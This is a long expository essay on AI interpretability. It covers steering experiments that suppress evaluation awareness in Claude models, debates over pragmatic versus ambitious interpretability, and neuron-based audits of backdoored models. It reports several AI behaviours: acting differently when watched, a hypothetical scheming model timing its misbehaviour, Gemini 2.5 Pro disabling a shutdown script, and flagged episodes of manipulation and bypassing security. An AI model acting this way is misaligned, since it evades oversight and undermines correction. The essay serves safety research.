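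Google DeepMind's December 2025 essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the result as a rise in misalignment from 0 to roughly 8 percent. That figure is accurate for the most effective vector on the honeypots, but it leaves out the weaker vectors and the test where nothing changed. An observed rate of 8 percent on 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15 percent, and the highest of 14 results tends to be an overestimate. If every vector had a true rate of 4 percent and the results were independent, the highest would reach at least 8 percent about half the time.

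### What each tool contributed

The dictionary was useful mainly for discovery. It showed that something related to fakery had grown stronger while the model was still reading the prompt, without anyone having to propose that concept first. But the researchers already had a reason to investigate, because they had seen the model mention tests more often as training went on. The dictionary gave them a second kind of evidence and a chance to notice other changes.

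Google DeepMind's team says that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts and that dictionaries did not beat this simpler kind of steering. There is little published evidence for that ranking. In its written discussion, Anthropic does not name the vector that reached 8 to 9 percent, and it describes one latent and one pair of prompts as especially effective in the longer audits. The experiment also wasn't designed to compare the vectors with one another. Anthropic scaled all the latents to the same length but multiplied the four prompt-based vectors by the same number, which left those four with different lengths. One vector could therefore have outperformed another just because it was longer.

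The case does support the more modest conclusion that two sentences written in a minute worked about as well as a dictionary that took a great deal of computation to train. The researchers could write those sentences because they already knew which concept they wanted to suppress.

Anthropic also tested whether the four latents from the rankings predict behaviour without steering. The final model mentioned tests too often for this, so the researchers collected ten answers to each honeypot from an earlier version. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the latents predicted misaligned actions better than chance, but only weakly, so whatever they represent explains only a small part of why the model behaved well in one trial and badly in another.

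### How much a partial suppression can prove

Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *r* when it treats a situation as real and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If steering makes it treat the situation as real in a share *q* of the trials, testers will measure a rate of

$$m = q\,r$$

A measured rate of 8 percent then implies a true rate of 8 percent if the steering always works, 16 percent if it works half the time and 40 percent if it works a fifth of the time. Nobody knows *q*, the fraction of the time it works. A drop in how often the model mentions tests is some evidence that the steering works, but a vector could stop the model from writing about its suspicions without removing them.

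The side effects of subtracting the vectors could instead make the measured rate of misbehaviour too high. Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors may represent something about ethical behaviour as well as recognition of tests, in which case subtracting them would create misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The prompts don't mention good or bad conduct, which makes this less likely, and Google DeepMind's team doubts that it happened. It seems harder to rule out a subtler effect, in which the model pays less attention to signs of fraud and fakery and so cooperates with more harmful requests even in real use, where those signs are a good reason to refuse. The measured rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often the model would misbehave outside a test.

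Anthropic's main conclusion is that awareness explains part, but not all, of the new model's improvement over earlier models on certain tests. This comparative claim is easier to defend. It is also conservative, because Anthropic steered only the new model, and Claude Sonnet 4 might also have done worse if the researchers had weakened its recognition of tests.

None of this would reassure someone worried about a model that deliberately hides its aims. In a discussion of *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, one participant argued that some of the test situations could easily occur in real use, so the model could not have known they were tests. Another replied that a scheming model would do best to misbehave very rarely, when it was very confident that the situation was real. Steering that makes a scenario seem somewhat more real might never make a model that confident.

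### The same test on later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 two months later, with a different result. Steering made the model mention tests less often but barely changed how often it misbehaved, according to Tim Hua. Hua had run similar experiments, and Anthropic used his prompts for some of its vectors. Anthropic had stopped training on situations that resembled honeypots and instead used ordinary conversations, including some in which a user's problem had a convenient but unethical solution. Hua guesses that this change made the new model rely less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well.

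Incomplete suppression could also explain the result. Anthropic steered only the middle layer, and the model still mentioned tests some of the time. Hua would be more confident if steering at several layers eliminated those mentions. Someone replying to Hua pointed out that a vector might eliminate them by making the model less willing to say controversial things, without stopping it from recognizing tests.

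Anthropic (2026) ran another version of the test on Claude Opus 4.6, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Weakening the representation of testing modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. It made the model mention tests less often but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness of being tested. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or asking whether a situation is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be very hard to find out which is right.

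Steering is only part of Anthropic's safety argument for that model. The company's *Sabotage Risk Report* considers evaluation awareness alongside experience with earlier models, the incentives created by training and the model's limited reliability on complex tasks.

Anthropic used its dictionary more broadly for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of that model's system card, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from training and monitored latents for concepts such as evaluation awareness, deception and distress. The summary's chapter on *White-Box Interpretability* adds that the system flagged transcripts in which a latent's activation was in the top 1 percent. The flagged transcripts included episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. In one case, a latent for guilt over wrongdoing was active as the model proposed emptying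 files instead of deleting them. This monitoring is closer to the original purpose of a dictionary than steering is, because reviewers can follow many concepts at once and then read the transcripts to check each flag.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique from June 2026, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness and that its evaluators are mostly models from the same family as the one they judge, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique argues that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but it does not claim that the model is unsafe.

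### The case for practical tasks

In its essay, the Google DeepMind team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. Since future models aren't available, it picks a measurable task on a current model, called a proxy task, that should track progress toward the goal. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops something more complicated only when those fail.

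The team's main evidence is its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it tried to reduce reconstruction error while keeping few latents active. The numbers improved, but nobody could tell from the error what a dictionary was good for. Only practical tests, such as the probes for harmful requests, showed that. Much like Peng and colleagues, Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that dictionaries help with unknown concepts but do worse than simpler methods on known ones.

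An investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the case for simple methods. While solving a series of maths problems, the model learned that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script even when asked to allow the shutdown. Although this looked like self-preservation, the researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. The model always complied once they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, so they never needed to examine its activations.

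The team also has technical reasons to doubt that complete understanding is achievable. Some reconstruction error remains even as dictionaries grow. When researchers remove one component of a network, others partly compensate (self-repair), which obscures what the removed component did. Current models also act through long chains of reasoning and tool use, which are far harder to trace than a single prediction.

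The Google DeepMind team concedes that it can't rule out ambitious work succeeding. It doesn't want that work to stop and regards it as one bet among several. The team also calls current alignment tests, including the ones in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 case, highly contrived. It is confident that there is a better way than steering to suppress evaluation awareness, but doesn't know what it is.

### The case for understanding the whole model

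Eight months before that essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set a much larger goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up with a high probability of finding problems such as deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems they found, and scan it again. Amodei expected interpretability to reach this point within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic aimed for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

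The argument starts from the limits of behavioural tests. A deceptive model can't be trusted to reveal its deception in its answers, and testers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it. Amodei expects AI to become extremely powerful within a few years and considers it "basically unacceptable" for people to know so little about how such systems work. Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness supports this concern, since its perfect score on the honeypots would have been misleading if nobody had investigated further.

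Amodei's goal does not strictly require a complete dictionary, because a scan can find most problems even if it misses some features. But Amodei also hopes to block all jailbreaks systematically, which would require a much more complete one. He writes that over 30 million features have been found in Claude 3 Sonnet, out of perhaps a billion, but the gap is larger than these figures suggest because most of the latents in that dictionary were dead.

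Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied to the pragmatic turn in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue, while a proper debugger can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. The comparison fits the Claude Sonnet 4.5 case, where at least two explanations for why the model deleted the files remained after a dozen steering experiments.

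Gao also argues that future models may be very different from current ones, and that researchers can predict which changes will break a safety method if they know why it works. Without that knowledge, they may get no warning. For example, the same kind of steering had a different effect in Claude Opus 4.5, one model later, and nobody can say for certain why.

Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks measurable progress. One test replaces a model's activations with the values that a written explanation predicts and measures how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so there is plenty of room to improve. In 2022, researchers' explanation of how a model did a simple language task involved more than two dozen attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens), each with 64 channels. Gao's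 team has since explained tasks of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did so by training new models with very sparse connections, and this approach can't itself scale to the largest models. Gao hopes first for a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, and admits that full understanding may be impossible.

A sceptic replying to Gao doubted that the goal is well defined. No person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than current methods do, the work is hard to distinguish from pragmatic research. A supporter replied that, with pragmatic tools, developers who train a model against a warning signal may teach it to hide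 the signal. Deeper understanding might let them correct the cause instead.

### Breakthroughs and misleading measures

Critics of the pragmatic approach also objected more generally that nobody can plan a scientific breakthrough by working backward from its uses. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories of mechanics and evolution would change the world, and they might have chosen different projects if they had considered only those likely to pay off within ten years. Google DeepMind's team advises researchers to explore freely for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, and then either find a task that confirms their discovery or move on. Critics worry that this would end the most important work too early.

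The team concedes that the critics may be right and says its members disagree about how much free exploration to allow. It replies that researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work, so the field as a whole probably needs more work that isn't driven by curiosity.

The Google DeepMind team's best example fits the objection to its advice better than the advice itself. The steering experiments Jack Lindsey led at Anthropic began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told the team that measurable tasks help as a final check but not much during the research. The team attributes the experiments' success partly to Lindsey's good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

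A practical score can also stop tracking the real aim, especially once people try to improve it. A team that judged its vectors only by how rarely the model mentioned a test would count all 14 as successes, though many hardly changed what the model did. Judging them by how much misbehaviour they produced would be worse, because the highest-scoring vector might simply be one that makes a model misbehave. Google DeepMind's team makes this last point itself and recommends regularly looking for ways a task could mislead. This is sensible, but it gives no rule for telling when a measure has failed. Some critics add that if every project must beat simple methods on a practical score, work that only improves understanding will gradually disappear.

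### Whether full mapping was ever the right goal

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, thinks mechanistic interpretability was mistaken from the start. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he and Hiscott compare neural networks to weather systems and brains. People who study complex systems usually look for higher-level patterns. Meteorologists predict storms without following every molecule, and psychologists explain decisions without tracing each neuron.

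The essay mainly argues that a leading model can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model, the model would not have needed to be so large. A summary has to omit unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott also review a decade of disappointing methods. One technique for highlighting the important parts of an image gave nearly the same results after researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values, much as sparse autoencoders later got good scores on untrained transformers.

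Hendrycks, who helped develop representation engineering with Zou and colleagues, recommends this top-down approach. But the compression argument also counts against it, because a single direction for honesty leaves out far more of the model than a dictionary does, and it can also fail in unusual cases. The argument is strongest against the hope that one person could understand a whole model, and weaker against a large catalogue that people or other AI systems search as needed, which is closer to how Anthropic used its dictionary on Claude Mythos Preview.

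In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts disputes the claim that interpretability has produced almost nothing. He lists discoveries about the insides of networks that led to better designs for language and vision models. Those designs improved performance, but Hendrycks is mainly concerned with safety. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic published four months after the essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott, is a better counterexample for safety. It relied on both a dictionary and the simple directions that Hendrycks favours.

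### Where the teams stand

Google DeepMind's team has changed its position the most. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead".

Anthropic has kept Amodei's long-term goal while using whatever tools seem to work on each new model, including natural language autoencoders. Gao's essay is a personal opinion and does not commit OpenAI's interpretability team to the ambitious approach. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* argues that people can still make the most advanced systems understandable. It treats timing as the main uncertainty, since companies may widely deploy superintelligent systems first.

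## Individual neurons as a dictionary that needs no training

Most researchers who try to describe a model completely assume that they must first train a dictionary. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that a model's own neurons already form a usable one. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Goodfire, states this view most boldly. Cammarata had studied single neurons at OpenAI and helped persuade the field that most of them were too tangled to interpret. If this view is right, an investigator can take a list of parts straight from the model's weights, and several complaints about sparse autoencoders no longer apply.

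### Why researchers set neurons aside

Early results on neurons, the units inside each layer's MLP, were discouraging. Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of their one-layer model from 0 to 14 for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Superposition could explain these results, because it would force a network to use each neuron for several features. Anthropic gave this reason for looking beyond neurons in 2024, writing that each concept is spread across many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

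The study of Claude 3 Sonnet seemed to confirm this. Templeton and colleagues found that latents scored higher than neurons on an automated measure of interpretability. For 82 percent of the latents they sampled, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 explains only 9 percent of the variance, so the dictionary did not simply reproduce the neurons.

Two good descriptions of the same model can use different units, so the low correlations don't show that neurons are meaningless. The interpretability scores are better evidence, but they measure only how well an explanation fits the texts that activate a neuron, not what the neuron does to the model's output. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether their latents captured the model's own computation.

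### A steering vector with a trigger

Jasmine Shone, who worked in Anthropic's Fellows Program, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic looked at the output side. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, start from the way an MLP computes its result. Each neuron *n* has an activation *a*ₙ, which depends on the text, and a vector *w*ₙ, which training has fixed. The MLP adds up the products and puts the sum into the residual stream:

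$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_n a_n(x)\, w_n$$

This has the same form as a sparse autoencoder's decoder, except that it is exact and leaves no reconstruction error. In most recent models, the activation is itself a product of two readings of the residual stream:

$$a_n(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU that keeps large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first reading works as a gate. If the first reading is 3 and the second is −2, SiLU turns the 3 into about 2.86. Multiplying that by −2 gives an activation of about −5.7, and the neuron adds −5.7*w*ₙ. If the first reading is −4, the activation is about 0.14 and the neuron adds almost nothing. Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because it pushes along one fixed line, and the text determines when, how far and in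 which direction it pushes.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why the output matters. It is active when a prompt asks about a password-cracking tool and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two subjects share only the name John, since the tool is called John the Ripper. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had already provided automatic descriptions of every neuron in this model, with scores similar to those of a human expert. Its description of this neuron covers only when the neuron activates and does not mention John. An operator who used the neuron to detect hacking tools would get false alarms from Bible study, but the neuron would work well as a steering vector for making the model say "John".

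Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that shows which concepts a model is ready to put into words. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This answers another old objection to neurons, that each layer might use its own code.

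However, the J-lens translates vectors into words, so it can fail on variables that have no word attached, such as the internal counter in Lewis Smith's example. It could misread a neuron that updates the counter or find nothing there.

### Cars, cats and dogs

Cammarata's argument begins with InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Its most famous mixed neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as evidence that the network had used one neuron for unrelated things because it had run out of neurons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

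Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. But no later neuron reads that combination, and as far as Cammarata knows, nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

Superposition is still possible without these examples, since the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues fit five features into two dimensions. Cammarata's better evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data the same but added architectural changes that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

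He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix unrelated things, because the smallest versions should then have mixed them the most.

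Cammarata's figures for language models are rougher and come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron can push in two directions, and he counts each direction, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

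The weak point is deciding what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic is also weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, and a different threshold for weak activity would change its score. People are also good at finding connections after the fact, so a rater who accepts a shared V shape as a connection may accept nearly anything. Watching a neuron grow from "iy" to "do it yourself" is much more convincing, because the training history shows where the connection came from. Cammarata says that the percentages depend on such choices and should be taken only as a rough guide, and he presents the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

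Chris Potts of Stanford, who had defended interpretability research against Hendrycks, told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda called the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the overall picture. Other researchers were far more enthusiastic, and one called it the most important AI paper of the year.

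### Predicting a neuron from its description

In November 2026, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published measurements that depend less on what anyone counts as a single concept. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short description of a neuron could predict its behaviour in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons on each token.

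They first set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations to zero each time the model ran. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. The model therefore relies mostly on a small minority of its neurons for any given text, though that can still be many neurons. In a layer with 12,288 neurons, the remaining 7.8 percent would be about 960, while fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token in Sonnet's dictionaries. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported a result more favourable to neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder latents, and they traced circuits through the neurons directly.

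Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write new passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

Random text is an easy comparison, and sparse autoencoders had received good automated scores even on untrained models. A third test is harder to pass because it involves the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the predictions worse, and then put back activations that a model had guessed token by token from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a simulation could repair. For example, if switching off the neuron had raised the loss from 2.00 to 2.10,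 and all of that was repairable, the guessed activations would have lowered it to about 2.03.

These results mostly concern strong activations, above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Tigges and colleagues found that the model depends more on strong activations and that descriptions fit them better. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others. But some were polysemantic, including one that mainly concerned Colorado but had a rare second role for tornadoes. A rare role hardly affects the average loss, so these tests could miss a dangerous one. A dictionary with a low reconstruction error can lack an important latent for the same reason.

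### Detection, steering and audits

Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap's second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reported practical tests. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons for a task using the passages that activate each neuron most, its automated description and the J-lens reading of its output. This required no labelled examples or further training.

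The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Dictionary latents also tend to do worse than trained probes. An operator with labelled examples of harmful requests is still better off training a probe. Neurons are more useful when a new kind of misuse appears and nobody has collected examples yet, because selecting them only requires searching existing descriptions.

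The steering results were better, as adding the selected neurons' output vectors changed the behaviour of open models about as well as trained methods did. On AxBench, by contrast, latents chosen by their labels did much worse than a trained vector. The difference makes sense if Arad and colleagues are right that a steering direction should be chosen for what it makes the model write, because Shone and Dunlap looked at what their neurons made the model write. Matching trained vectors is still a modest achievement for ordinary requests, because prompting beat all of them on AxBench.

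Neurons have an advantage in audits of fine-tuned models because fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights but leaves it in the same place, so an auditor can compare every neuron with its earlier version. Shone and Dunlap did this for models with backdoors, models with emergent misalignment, and models that had acquired a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output (subliminal learning). They identified neurons behind the trained behaviours and built auditing methods that find such behaviours from the weights.

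Comparing weights doesn't require the model to misbehave during a test, so a model can't defeat the method by recognizing the test. But the method requires the earlier version of the model, and these behaviours were all implanted on purpose. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This fits OpenAI's explanation of emergent misalignment, in which bad advice activates a character that the model could already imitate.

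Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. These models score lower on WMDP-cyber, a set of questions about that knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods they tested had probably hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, in some cases through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. A developer who relied on the lower test scores would have thought the models safer than they were.

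### Whether knowing every neuron means knowing every feature

Two dictionaries trained from different random seeds can share fewer than half of their latents, so it is hard to say that either is part of the model itself. Anyone who lists a model's neurons gets the same list, and the model certainly computes with every neuron on it. Descriptions of what the neurons do are less reliable. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the collection of texts used to produce it, and the description of the neuron that adds "John" left out its main effect.

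A fixed list also allows an exhaustive search. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4 percent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus.

This looks like the kind of statement about every part of a model that Elhage and colleagues wanted, but it covers only one question and very strong pushes. The strongest were 1.25 times as long as a typical activation of the whole residual stream. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the same prompts ran in different batches. The search also tested neurons one at a time, not in any of the roughly 98 billion possible pairs, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiment with recipes showed that parts of a model can have effects together that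 none has alone.

Combinations of neurons matter because, as Shone and Dunlap found, making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Suppose the right answer leads the next-best answer by 3, and ten neurons each add 0.5 to the right answer's score. Switching off any one of them leaves a lead of 2.5, and the answer changes only after seven are off. An investigator who tested the neurons one at a time would therefore conclude that none was needed.

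Shone and Dunlap argue that such facts are still readable, because the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. This works well for an investigator who already has a fact in mind and wants to know how the model recalls it. It is less useful for finding unknown dangers because, as with dictionary latents, dangerous knowledge could be spread over several neurons with harmless descriptions. Checking every group of five neurons in Qwen3-8B would mean checking about 10²⁶ groups.

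Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure and the estimate that 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job can both be true, because they measure different things. Someone could know what every component of a radio does and still be unable to explain how the radio separates two stations. Cammarata accepts that the essay offers no full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

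The arithmetic of the residual stream shows how a concept can exist without a neuron of its own. Let *p* be a concept direction, such as one for deception, *x*₀ the vector that a token starts with, and *o*ⱼ the outputs of the attention heads. In the usual design, the reading along *p* at a later layer splits exactly into

$$p \cdot x = p \cdot x_0 + \sum_j p \cdot o_j + \sum_n a_n\,(p \cdot w_n)$$

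where the last sum covers all the neurons in earlier layers. If the neuron with an activation of −5.7 has *p·w*ₙ = −0.2, it contributes about 1.1 to the reading. An investigator can therefore trace an alarm from a linear probe back to particular neurons without the reconstruction error that a dictionary would introduce, although the attention terms need a separate explanation.

But the same reading could come from a thousand neurons that contribute 0.01 each, for a total of 10. Each might have a correct description unrelated to deception. The probe would detect the concept easily, but a person reading the full list of neurons would have no reason to add up those thousand unless they already had *p*.
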